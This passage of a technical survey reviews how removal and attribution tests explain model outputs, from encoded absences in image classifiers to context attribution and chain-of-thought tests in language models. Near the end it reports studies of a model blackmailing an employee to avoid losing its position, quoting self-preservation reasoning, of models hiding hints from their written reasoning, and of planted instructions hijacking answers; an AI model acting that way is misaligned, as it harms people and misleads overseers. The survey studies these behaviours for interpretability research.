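Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, apply a similar idea to the words of a text. They mask the highest-scoring tenth, recalculate all the scores on what remains, and repeat. In the worked example with the all-zero baseline, this removes $c$ first. Both copies then score zero, and once one is removed, the other scores 1. The procedure shows that a copy matters, but the order of removal determines which copy scores 1. Chen and colleagues report the same arbitrariness in step-by-step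 searches for OR gates. Madsen and colleagues also test beam search, which follows several promising orders at once.

### Averaging and guessing the interactions

The Shapley interaction index averages $\Delta_{ij}(S)$ over the sets of other features, much as the Shapley value averages single effects:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S).$$

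In the worked example, the interaction score is −1 for the two copies. For $c$ and $d$, it is 2 with the $d = 1$ baseline but 0 with the all-zero baseline, because removing $d$ then does nothing. The score also detects redundancy among three copies, where it is −0.5 for each pair.

The index can miss interactions because opposite ones can cancel. If a model outputs 1 whenever at least two of three features are present, any two are both needed when the third is absent, but either is enough when it is present. The index for every pair is then 0, although removing any two features from the full input changes the output. Since the index uses only the model's outputs, it also can't distinguish a preempted copy from an overdetermining one.

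Calculating the index exactly also takes every subset. Sparse methods avoid this by assuming that few interactions matter. Let $k_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ keeps its actual value and 0 if it has its baseline value. With the $d = 1$ baseline, the worked example becomes

$$v = k_a + k_b - k_a k_b + 2k_c k_d,$$

which uses only four of the 16 possible terms. For 20 features, a formula with no interactions above pairs has 211 coefficients. An investigator can estimate them from a few hundred runs on random combinations, or from fewer if most of the coefficients are zero.

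Extensive redundancy violates the assumption, because with ten copies of the report, the formula written in this form has 1,023 non-zero terms. Random testing also works poorly, because the output changes only when all ten copies are removed. If each copy has an independent 50% chance of removal, that happens on average in one run out of 1,024.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) tests adversarial combinations as well as random ones when it checks whether supposedly unimportant components can be removed. It adjusts how much of each component is removed, step by step, in whichever direction increases the error. This can uncover a damaging combination that random sampling would almost never find. But the search needs small adjustments to change the error, and where many components can fully replace each other, such adjustments may have almost no effect on the output.

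## Whether a feature missing from the input can influence the output

An investigator can find a backup cause by removing the right group of features, because the cause is present in the input, but a feature that was never in the input can't be removed. In the worked example, removing features with the all-zero baseline therefore never reveals that the output depends on the missing retraction. Similarly, if a network calls a dog an Irish setter partly because the picture shows no spaniel's snout, an investigator can cover every part of the picture in turn without finding this out.

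### Units that respond to an absence

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, give this kind of dependence a definition. Let $z$ be the activity of a unit on an input $x$, and let $C$ be 1 if some concept is present in the input and 0 if it isn't. The unit encodes the absence of the concept, in the context of $x$, if

$$z(x, C=1) < z(x, C=0).$$

A concept here is any family of input patterns with a common effect on the unit, such as pictures of dog snouts. The definition concerns an intervention, so adding the concept to the input has to lower the unit's activity. It isn't enough for the activity to tend to be low when the concept is present.

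To build such a unit, a network needs a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept and a source of positive activation for that weight to reduce. The positive activation can come from another concept, an average over the previous layer, or a constant term. The unit $r(c-d)$ from the worked example has both the negative weight and the positive source, and adding a retraction to the file lowers it from 1 to 0. In a file with no witness statement, the unit is at 0 with or without a retraction, which is why the definition mentions the context.

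Hesse and colleagues first built a network by hand, copying a model of how flies see motion. Some of a fruit fly's neurons respond to movement in one direction and are less active if there is also movement in the opposite direction. This helps the fly tell sideways motion from an approaching predator, whose outline spreads in several directions at once. The network has a detector $L$ for left-to-right motion, a detector $R$ for right-to-left motion, and two outputs, $L - R$ and $(L + R)/2$. If each detector outputs 1 when its motion is present and 0 otherwise, a left-to-right sequence gives outputs of 1 and 0.5, and a sequence with both motions gives 0 and 1.

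Hesse and colleagues then explained the first output with Integrated Gradients and with a search for the image patches that activate it most. Both methods identified only left-to-right motion. They would have given the same result for a unit that computes $L$ alone.

A second small network learned the same design from data. Its training images each contained 8 to 12 red, blue or mixed pixels, half also contained one green pixel, and the network had to decide whether green was present. Its "no green" output adds a signal from the red and blue pixels and subtracts a signal from any green pixel. In an image without green, covering a red pixel therefore lowers the "no green" output, and covering pixels never reveals green's role. An investigator might conclude that the network recognises these images by their red and blue pixels, even though those are just as common in images with green. Training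 did not always succeed, and Hesse and colleagues report the best of five runs, so the example shows only that a network can learn such a unit.

### Searching where the feature is present

Hesse and colleagues propose two remedies, one of which is non-target attribution. It explains the output for a class using inputs from other classes. To find out what the "no green" output depends on, an investigator takes an image that contains a green pixel and calculates each pixel's score for "no green". The green pixel gets a negative score.

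A removal test can also show that a feature's absence affects the output, if the test is run on an input that contains the feature. In the worked example, a file with both copies of the report, the statement and a retraction has an output of 1. Removing the retraction raises the output to 3, so its leave-one-out effect is −2. Masking cannot show this effect on a file that already lacks a retraction, and it is hard to know which other inputs to try.

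The other remedy, which helps with this, is to search for the inputs that make a unit's activity as low as possible, measured before the network cuts negative values off at zero. For the hand-built motion detector, the search finds right-to-left motion.

Computing attributions for every class on every image would take too long on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Hesse and colleagues therefore used the search to shortlist, for each unit, the ten patches that lowered its activation most and the photographs those patches came from. Negative attributions averaged 178 on those photographs and 112 on random ones. The figure for random photographs is high partly because Integrated Gradients is noisy, so a negative score alone is weak evidence of an encoded absence.

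### Pasting patches into photographs

Adding the suspected concept gives better evidence. For each unit in the last layer before the classification, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 photographs that activated it most, pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each, and measured the unit's activation again. The table shows the average activation over all units in three standard image classifiers.

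| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

Any pasted patch hides part of the photograph and adds edges, so the random patches serve as a control. In VGG19 and ResNet-50, random patches lowered activity slightly and the least activating patches lowered it much more, which is strong evidence of suppression in these two convolutional networks.

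The effect is small in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. A random patch lowers activity by 0.04 and a least activating patch by 0.10. The measure also differs, because the token from which ViT-B/16 takes its answer hardly responded to a patch in the corner. Hesse and colleagues instead recorded the lowest activity among all the tokens, which picks out the strongest local suppression. This shows some inhibition near the patch but gives little evidence of how the patch affects the transformer's answers.

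An older method by Mu and Andreas (2020) describes units with logical formulas that can contain "not". When Hesse and colleagues pasted in the concepts that followed "not", average activity in VGG19 was 2.51, about the same as the 2.53 with random patches. A "not" in these formulas means that the concept doesn't overlap with the unit's activity, which can happen even if the concept doesn't suppress the unit.

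In ResNet-50, the patches that suppressed a unit often came from a class similar to the one the unit supports. For example, one unit that supports "Border collie" responds to parts of collies and is suppressed by parts of Leonbergers, another large breed. Ruling out similar breeds is a sensible way to tell dogs apart. But Hesse and colleagues chose the three patches in each illustration by hand from the eight lowest. They show all eight for two of the three units, and these full sets are more mixed.

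### Whether the definition is too generous

In a statistical test against random patches, all 512 units in the last layer of VGG19 encoded absences, as did 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in ViT-B/16. Hesse and colleagues take this as a sign that the phenomenon is systematic. It also suggests that the definition rules out very little, because a unit qualifies if a single pattern lowers its activation in a single context. Networks have so many negative weights that nearly every unit will have such a pattern.

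If the unit is the probability of a class, the definition becomes almost trivial. Probabilities add up to 1, so strong evidence for any other class, such as fire engines, lowers the probability of "Irish setter". By the definition, the probability of "Irish setter" therefore encodes the absence of fire engines. Beebee raised the same difficulty about the neighbour's orchids.

A more demanding test is whether suppression changes the network's classification. For each photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly, Hesse and colleagues found the most important unit and pasted its eight least activating patches around the photograph's border. The classification changed for 84% of photographs, compared with 8% for random patches. But the patches can also add evidence for another class, as a picture of a Leonberger's head does for "Leonberger". When the researchers allowed the patches only to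 lower units' activations, the classification changed for 8.2% of photographs, compared with 3.5% for random patches.

Suppression alone made a difference of about five percentage points. Hesse and colleagues call this a conservative estimate because they chose the patches to suppress only one unit, but it is still far below the near-universal figures that the definition gives. An investigator can narrow the definition by stating which alternatives count. A picture of a collie could easily have been a picture of a Leonberger, so the absence of Leonberger features is worth reporting, while the absence of fire engines isn't.

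### A bias that works through absence

In a public collection of skin lesion photographs, many benign lesions appear next to colourful patches, and a classifier can learn to use the patches instead of the lesions. To study a more extreme version of this problem, Hesse and colleagues used a training set in which every benign image had a colourful patch and no malignant image did.

A common remedy is to penalise a network during training for any attribution that falls on the patch. The penalty normally covers only the output for the correct class, here "benign". Hesse and colleagues call this presence debiasing. They added a second penalty for the patch's influence on the "malignant" output. The table shows average accuracy over five training runs.

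| Training | Patches on benign images | No patches | Patches on malignant images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Presence debiasing | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Presence and absence debiasing | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

When no image had a patch, the network without debiasing correctly classified 99% of malignant lesions and 4% of benign ones. It classified nearly every lesion as malignant because the patch was absent. Presence debiasing stopped the patch from raising the "benign" output, but the patch still lowered the "malignant" output. Either effect alone is enough to bias the classification, which depends on which output is higher.

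An ordinary removal test would have worked here on half of the data. Covering the patch on a benign image would have changed the answer, but a malignant image had no patch to cover, so a developer who examined only the malignant verdicts would have found nothing wrong. On the benign images, measuring the difference between the two outputs, rather than one output alone, would also have revealed both routes at once.

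A network trained on images without patches also reached 0.81, and Hesse and colleagues conclude that their method removes the bias. The last column of the table doesn't support this. With both penalties, the network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 43% of those with one, so a patch still made it miss about half of the cancers it would otherwise have found. With presence debiasing alone, it recognised 17% of malignant lesions with a patch, so the second penalty reduced the bias considerably but didn't remove it.

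When only half of the training data had the bias, all three networks had almost the same accuracy on images without patches, at 0.82 or 0.83. With patches on the malignant images, accuracy was 0.41 with no debiasing, 0.46 with presence debiasing and 0.64 with both. A developer who tested only on images without patches would have missed the problem in all three networks.

### Explaining "no tumour"

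Some classifiers are supposed to report an absence. *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2023) applies attribution to thyroid scans in which a model has found no nodule. The maps highlight the border of the image, which the paper takes to mean that the model does not concentrate on any part of the inside. But the maps look the same when the model has missed a nodule, so they can't help a doctor catch the error.

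Chockler and Halpern argue that their definition of an explanation applies unchanged to the answer "no tumour". Under this definition, fixing the chosen pixels must make "no tumour" very likely, and at least one of those pixels must be part of a cause of that answer.

Rare conditions create a difficulty. Suppose a classifier finds a tumour in one of every 1,000 scans from the general population. If we fix a single pixel at its healthy value and draw the rest of the scan at random, the classifier will answer "no tumour" at least about 99.9% of the time. If the pixel also belongs to a set of pixels whose change would turn the answer to "tumour", it qualifies as a very good explanation, although nobody would accept it as a reason to believe the brain is healthy.

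Chockler and Halpern therefore restrict the cases. They draw the scans from patients whose doctors suspect a tumour and require probabilities very close to 1. If half of those scans lead to "tumour", fixing one uninformative pixel gives "no tumour" only half of the time, so an explanation has to include pixels from all the likely sites. Another option is to consider only scans in which everything outside the most suspicious regions has a neutral colour. A radiologist does something similar when pointing to the most worrying spot and explaining why it isn't a tumour.

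They also suggest using medical knowledge to shorten the explanation. If every tumour covered at least a square of 10 by 10 pixels, then healthy values at every tenth pixel in each direction (400 pixels in a 200 by 200 image) would rule one out. But a classifier's output need not depend on whether there is a tumour. A network that responds to a mark left by the scanner could still output "tumour" with all 400 pixels at healthy values.

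Explanations for a "no tumour" output are harder to find than to define. ReX restores pixels in order of rank, but a tumour could be anywhere in the brain, so there is no obvious way to rank pixels for "no tumour". If the model already outputs "no tumour" for a fully masked scan, no pixels need restoring and the smallest sufficient set is empty.

For this reason, Kelly, Yaacov, Chockler and colleagues (2026) use a different kind of explanation in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*. A counterfactual image is a slightly altered copy that gets the other answer. To make one from a healthy scan, their program finds the most similar scan that the classifier labels diseased and uses ReX to find which of its pixels are responsible for that label. It then marks a small rectangle in the healthy scan and moves the values inside it, step by step, towards those of the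 responsible pixels. If the answer doesn't change, it tries a larger rectangle.

The 560 brain scans and 277 skin photographs tested were all those the classifiers called healthy, rightly or wrongly. The best version changed the classifiers' answer for 85% of the brain scans and 67% of the skin photographs while staying within limits on how much the image could change. Two methods based on image generators did worse within the same limits. When larger changes were allowed, the generators and a method that pasted in the diseased region succeeded more often on the skin photographs, sometimes by replacing the whole lesion.

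The classifier missed a tumour in one brain scan, but a small alteration to the scan was enough to change its answer to "tumour". The alteration shows an auditor what the classifier would have had to receive to detect the tumour, which no mask could show. Kelly and colleagues don't require the altered rectangle to look like real disease, since the purpose is to expose what the classifier accepts as a tumour. However, the change of answer may be due to the rectangle's outline, although a final step smooths it. Filling the same rectangle with arbitrary values, as Hesse and colleagues did with random patches, would help to separate the effect of the outline from that of the contents.

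Earlier work also added features to find out which absences matter. Hesse and colleagues credit a 2018 paper by Dhurandhar and others with explaining classifications partly by what is missing. For example, a handwritten 3 lacks the strokes that would close it into an 8. The paper's image experiments used only black-and-white digits, where a black pixel means no ink. In a photograph, a black pixel may be part of a black dog, so no pixel value stands for absence.

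### Refusing by default

A language model's output can also depend on something missing from the prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked the same question about Michael Batkin, it apologised and said it had no record of such a person.

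They traced the difference by building a copy of the model from more interpretable units they call features, which are detectors in the sense used above. Detectors for the chat format activate a group of "can't answer" detectors by default, and detectors for familiar names suppress that group. The model therefore apologizes about Batkin partly because no familiar name is present.

Replacing "Michael Batkin" with "Michael Jordan" in the question tests whether the absence of a familiar name affects the output. Deleting "Michael Batkin" would be a poor test, because the shortened question would still contain no familiar name. Comparing the two names also revealed the suppressed detectors, which diagrams for a single prompt omit by default because they show only active ones.

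When Lindsey and colleagues activated the familiar-name detectors on the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the "known answer" detectors on the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical". But activating the detectors for unknown names did not make the model refuse the Jordan question, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the detectors' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

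The same mechanism may explain one of the model's errors. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the familiar-name detectors were weakly active, which reduced the activity of the "can't answer" detectors. When the researchers suppressed the familiar-name detectors strongly enough, the model refused to answer, so the error had depended partly on a refusal signal that was too weak.

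### Tests that nobody ordered

In medical records, a missing test result can be as informative as a recorded one. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined 272 kinds of laboratory test in the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, the mere fact that a doctor had ordered the test was associated with whether the patient was alive three years later. Orders for most of these tests were associated with lower survival, but orders for 22, including some typical of routine check-ups, were associated with higher survival.

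For 118 of the 174 tests compared, the hour, weekday and similar data on when the test was ordered predicted survival more accurately than the measured value did. Among patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Among patients tested at 4 pm, 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count survived, as did 91.4% of those with an abnormally high one. Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they think a patient is ill.

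Gaps in a record can also carry information. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) found that patients in class 4 of a standard scale of ill health had about five times as many days with laboratory results as patients in class 1. Filling in the gaps doesn't necessarily erase this information. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model that estimates missing blood values before making a diagnosis, and acknowledges that the pattern of measurement remains partly accessible afterwards.

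This undermines the most natural removal test for such data, which is to blank out a result. Suppose a model's risk score is 0.1 for patients without a test, 0.3 for those with a normal result and 0.4 for those with an abnormal one. Blanking a normal result lowers the risk score from 0.3 to 0.1, so the result gets a score of +0.2, as if a normal result raised the risk. If the investigator instead keeps the fact that someone ordered the test and averages the output over possible results, half of them abnormal, the average is 0.35 and the normal result scores −0.05. The two scores have opposite signs because blanking also removes the fact that someone ordered the test.

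When a patient has no test result, the blank field lowers the risk score. Blanking the field doesn't reveal this effect, because the field is already blank. The investigator has to fill in a result and see how the score changes.

### How the positions judge an absence

Interventionists treat absence as one of a variable's values. On this view, the missing retraction is a cause of the output for the same reason as the witness statement, and pasting in a patch is an intervention like any other. But there are many ways to add a snout to a photograph that lacks one, since a snout may be large or small and has to cover something. The effect is definite only once the investigator specifies what to add and where. Investigators also need to distinguish effects on the model from effects on the patient. Filling in a blank in a patient's record changes the risk score, but as Agniel and colleagues point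 out, the hour of a blood test does not affect anyone's health.

Methods that start from the data can credit a feature's absence without any special remedy, because they average over the values the feature might have had. Suppose we know that a file contains both copies of the report and the witness statement. If half of such files also contain a retraction, the expected output is 2, and learning that this file has none raises it to 3. If only one in 100 contains a retraction, the expected output is 2.98, and learning the same thing raises it by only 0.02. The absence of a rare feature therefore gets very little credit, which solves the problem of the fire engines. But a rare feature may matter a great deal when it does occur, and this score would not show that.

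On the mechanistic view, the suppressing connection matters most. In Hesse and colleagues' construction, that connection is a negative weight from a detector, but it carries no signal on the input in question. The collie's own features produce the unit's activity. Dowe would count the missing Leonberger as a quasi-cause, while Schaffer's defence of causation without physical connection would allow us to call it a cause. The Jordan question is what Hall calls double prevention, because the familiar name suppresses a unit that would have blocked the answer. Blank laboratory results fit less well, since a model may receive a special code for "missing", which sends its own signal.

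Hesse and colleagues calculate non-target attribution with Integrated Gradients. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to this method, among others, so a negative score for a patch doesn't establish how the output would respond to a small change in that patch. This limitation doesn't affect the results from pasting patches or the accuracy figures for skin lesions, because both show what the networks did on actual inputs.

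## Removing text, images and reasoning steps from language models

A language model accepts prompts of different lengths, so an investigator can delete a sentence without replacing it, and what remains is still ordinary text. But deleting one sentence can change the meaning of another. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text in which John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John. Deletion also changes the positions of all the later words. To avoid this shift, some methods leave the text in place and block the model's attention layers from using it.

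The output is also harder to compare. A new run on the shortened prompt may produce the same answer in different words. Investigators therefore usually keep the original answer and measure how probable it is under the shortened prompt. If the answer $R$ consists of the tokens (words or parts of words) $r_1, \dots, r_m$, and the prompt consists of a context $C$ and a question $Q$, then

$$\log p(R \mid C, Q) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(r_i \mid C, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

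Measuring the probability of the original answer after removing part of the input takes only one pass through the network, because the model doesn't have to write anything new. But a lower probability may mean either that the model would now give a different answer or that it would phrase the same answer differently.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

Context attribution gives each part of a prompt a score for its contribution to the answer. ContextCite is the best-known method, and it works much like LIME with equal weight on all combinations:

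1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences, and let the model answer the question.
2. Draw random subsets of the sources, keeping each source with probability one half. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found 32 subsets sufficient.
3. For each subset, measure the probability $p$ of the original answer and convert it to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.
4. Fit a linear model to the log-odds, with a penalty on the size of the weights that sets most of them to zero (a method called LASSO).
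5. Use the weights as scores.

If $v_{ij}$ is 1 when subset $i$ includes source $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $y_i$ is the log-odds for subset $i$, the fit minimises

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(y_i - b - \sum_j w_j v_{ij}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|.$$

Suppose a model answers that a museum opened in 1911. Sentence A of the context gives that date, B mentions the museum's centenary in 2011, and C is about ticket prices. Four runs give these results:

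| Sentences kept | Probability of the answer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.88 | 2 |
| A | 0.73 | 1 |
| B | 0.12 | −2 |
| C | 0.05 | −3 |

Without the penalty, the weights that fit these runs are 4 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and the fitted value with no sentences is −3. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the value used in ContextCite, the weights for A and B shrink to 3.96 and 0.96, and the weight for C stays at 0.

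The method can go wrong when sources repeat each other, because a linear fit over all combinations splits the credit between them, as it did for the two copies of the report. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest setting aside a few of the random removals and checking whether the weights predict their results.

In one example, the context had 98 sentences, so an ordinary linear fit would have needed at least 99 runs. With the penalty, 32 runs are enough because most answers depend on only a few sentences. In theory, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. Attribution still takes 32 times as much computation as generating the answer. Removing one sentence at a time would take an average of 166 runs on the Wikipedia articles in one dataset, and 872 on the longest.

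With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or outperformed scores based on attention, gradients, text similarity and single removals. This comparison used two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, and graded the scores by further removals, which favours methods based on removal. A more convincing test used planted instructions that took over the model's answer, so the cause was known. ContextCite ranked the planted instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time, although two of the test sets had only about 20 examples each. In one apparent miss, the model refused to summarise an article about a town in New York State, and ContextCite gave the top rank to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model refused even without the planted text, so the ranking was probably right.

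A source can score highly without supporting the answer. If the model misreads a sentence and generates a false statement as a result, that sentence should score highly. A sentence that confirms the answer may also score near zero if the model had already learned the fact in training.

The score can also miss indirect influence. If an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence may get no sources, because the measurement keeps the first sentence in place and the age follows from it. For conversations with AI agents, *Tokengeist* (2026) traces a statement to earlier messages and then traces those messages to their own sources. This improved ContextCite's results on every measure for every model tested. The conversations in one dataset had a median of 77 sentences, more than the 64 removals used, so the fit depended heavily on the assumption that few sentences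 matter.

### Saving runs and finding combinations

*AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for single removals by using a smaller model to discard unpromising sources before the large model tests the rest. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) introduce AT2, which learns in advance how well each attention head's weights predict the effects of removal. Training takes about 64,000 passes through the model, but scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single pass. The scores were about as accurate as those from many removals on the same example. But they are predictions from the model's attention, so an investigator who needs certainty about one answer still has to remove the text.

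Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, 2026) estimate the leave-one-out effect of every token using a number of runs that does not have to grow with the prompt's length. They give each token a value from 0 (present) to 1 (removed), so that it can be partly removed, and treat the output as a smooth function of these values. One backward pass gives the slope for every token. Runs in random directions estimate how the function curves, and the method directly removes the few tokens whose estimates are least certain. For an error of about $\varepsilon$, the number of runs is proportional to $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$, and they prove that no method with the same kind of access can reduce this number by more than a constant factor.

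The guarantee requires the higher-order terms of the function to shrink quickly, and whether they do depends on how the investigator implements partial removal. Liaw and colleagues gradually masked attention in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, and found results consistent with this condition. Each run also takes more computation than an ordinary one and requires access to the network's internals.

If a passage appears twice, removing one copy leaves the other in place, so even exact leave-one-out effects would be zero for both. Such overlap is common when a search system supplies the documents, as *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) therefore look for interactions between features as well as individual effects. They noticed that when a large group of features interacts, smaller groups within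 it usually do too. Decision trees learn this pattern well, so the researchers fit trees to the model's outputs on random combinations of features and read the interactions off the trees. This predicted the outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than a sparse linear model and took about a tenth as many runs as their earlier method. But for a context of 100 sentences, their formula for the number of runs still gives between 1,300 and 5,300, compared with ContextCite's 32.

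### Cutting the reasoning short

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers hope to detect problems by reading it, which works only if the text is connected to what the model does. One test is to stop the reasoning early and make the model answer at once. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, did this after each of the $N$ steps in 1,880 correct solutions to mathematics problems. If $k^*$ is the smallest number of opening steps that gives the right answer, the redundancy is

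$$\rho = 1 - \frac{k^*}{N}.$$

Redundancy is the share of a solution's steps that aren't needed, so a 20-step solution that needs only its first step has a redundancy of 95%. Average redundancy for four models on two sets of problems ranged from 61% to 93%. In six of the eight pairings of model and problem set, the median solution needed only one step. Redundancy was lower on the hardest problems, but still between 46% and 85%.

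These figures probably overstate how much of the reasoning is useless. A lucky early answer counts even if the model would have changed its answer a step later. And since Zhai and colleagues included only correct solutions, a step that checks for mistakes looks redundant whenever there was no mistake to find. The count starts at one step, however, so it doesn't show whether the model could have answered with no reasoning. If it could have, the first step may not have helped either.

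Other results suggest that the last part of a model's reasoning often has little effect on its answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends, and that later steps don't change the answer's probability. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. In *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), dropping the final segment cut token use by 26.8% and lowered accuracy only from 92.8% to 92.6%.

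Another test is to put a mistake into the reasoning. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a model had solved correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B, a small model from 2024, then gave a wrong answer.

| Problems | Accuracy before the change | Wrong answers after it |
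|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Differences in the type of mistake between the datasets explain little of the pattern. When Jia and Mu changed only numbers, the error rate was still 16 times as high on hard arithmetic as on school mathematics.

A model that gives the right answer despite a mistake introduced into its written reasoning may have ignored the text, or it may have used the text to spot and correct the mistake. Jia and Mu had another language model separate the two cases. Depending on its instructions, it classed between 4% and 89% of the continuations that did not follow the mistake as silently ignoring it. The low error rate on easy problems therefore shows that the altered step did not determine the answer, but leaves open whether the model used the rest of the reasoning.

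In theory, reasoning should also matter more on some tasks than on others, because a network can carry out only a limited number of sequential operations per token. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) argues that if we replace the reasoning with text that doesn't depend on its content, accuracy falls to a ceiling set by the task, however the developer trained the model. When each step of a task needs the result of the one before, success depends entirely on what the model wrote. The same replacement may not lower accuracy at all on tasks the model can do without written reasoning.

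### Why resampling a step differs from deleting it

Suppose a model works out in one step of a solution that a number has 20 digits, and begins the next step with "Since there are 20 digits". Deleting only the earlier step may have no effect, because the next one repeats the result. The leave-one-out test correctly measures the effect of that edit, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the model had never written the step.

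In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measure the importance of a sentence in a model's reasoning by having the model generate everything from the start of that sentence again, 100 times. They keep the runs in which the new sentence has a different meaning, and compare their final answers with those from 100 runs that keep the original sentence. If $p$ is the distribution of answers with the original sentence and $p'$ the distribution with a different one, the sentence's importance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p' \,\|\, p)$, the same measure as for missingness bias. If the model gives the right answer in 80% of runs with the original sentence and 40% with a different one, and always the same wrong answer otherwise, the importance is $0.4\ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6\ln(0.6/0.2)$, or about 0.38.

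The choice of test changes which sentences seem to matter. When Bogdan and colleagues made the model answer immediately after each sentence, calculations had the largest effect. When they resampled instead, sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more. A calculation may be necessary for the answer, but once the model has set out a plan, it will usually redo the calculation if the investigator removes it. These results come from 20 solutions to ten problems by one model with 14 billion parameters.

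An idea removed from a model's reasoning often comes back later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed away, and counted how many attempts this took. They tested a scenario in which a model about to lose its position can blackmail an employee. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four attempts. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, lower than that of sentences that planned the blackmail.

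The method partly determines the result for plans, because if the comparison includes only runs in which no plan to blackmail ever reappears, few of those runs will end in blackmail. The small effect for self-preservation is more informative because the method doesn't guarantee it. It suggests that writing sentences about self-preservation did not lead the model to blackmail, though something inside the network related to self-preservation could have influenced both the sentences and the decision.

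Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other solutions had effects close to zero. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. A small effect from an edit may therefore mean only that the edit didn't fit the surrounding text, much as a grey square doesn't fit a photograph.

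### Hints that the reasoning doesn't mention

An investigator can also change the prompt and check whether the model's stated reasons reflect the change. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. They selected the cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer, very probably because of the hint, and counted how often its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39% (both models are from early 2025). Jia and Mu summarise the finding as less than 20%, which was true of many individual settings but not of these averages.

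Reasoning that never mentions a hint may still contribute to the hint's effect. Macar and colleagues chose 40 questions on which a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" made a wrong answer at least ten percentage points more likely. For each question, they took one line of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied its first sentence, first two sentences, and so on into a prompt without the hint, and had the model continue from each opening 100 times.

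The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. They conclude that the hint nudges many small decisions along the way. For example, the word "Wait", which often begins a correction, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint.

The copied text clearly influences the model towards the hinted answer even after the hint is removed, but it is less clear how much of that influence came from the hint. Macar and colleagues chose reasoning that ended in the hinted answer, and reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without a hint might have had a similar effect. Copying both kinds of reasoning and comparing their effects would show how much the hint contributed.

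### Withholding the image or half of the question

Some tests remove an entire kind of input. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) gave models questions from benchmarks about images but withheld the images. Gemini Pro still scored 42.9%, far better than guessing, on MMMU, a set of mostly multiple-choice questions at university level. Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% without images, 17.9 points more than the text-only model it is based on. Since neither model was given the images, the paper suggests that some of the questions may have leaked into Sphinx-X-MoE's training data.

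The same approach works with text alone. In a common task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier on the second sentence only. It was right about 67% of the time on one dataset, where guessing would give about 33%. The people who wrote the examples had left clues, such as the words "not" and "nobody" in contradictions.

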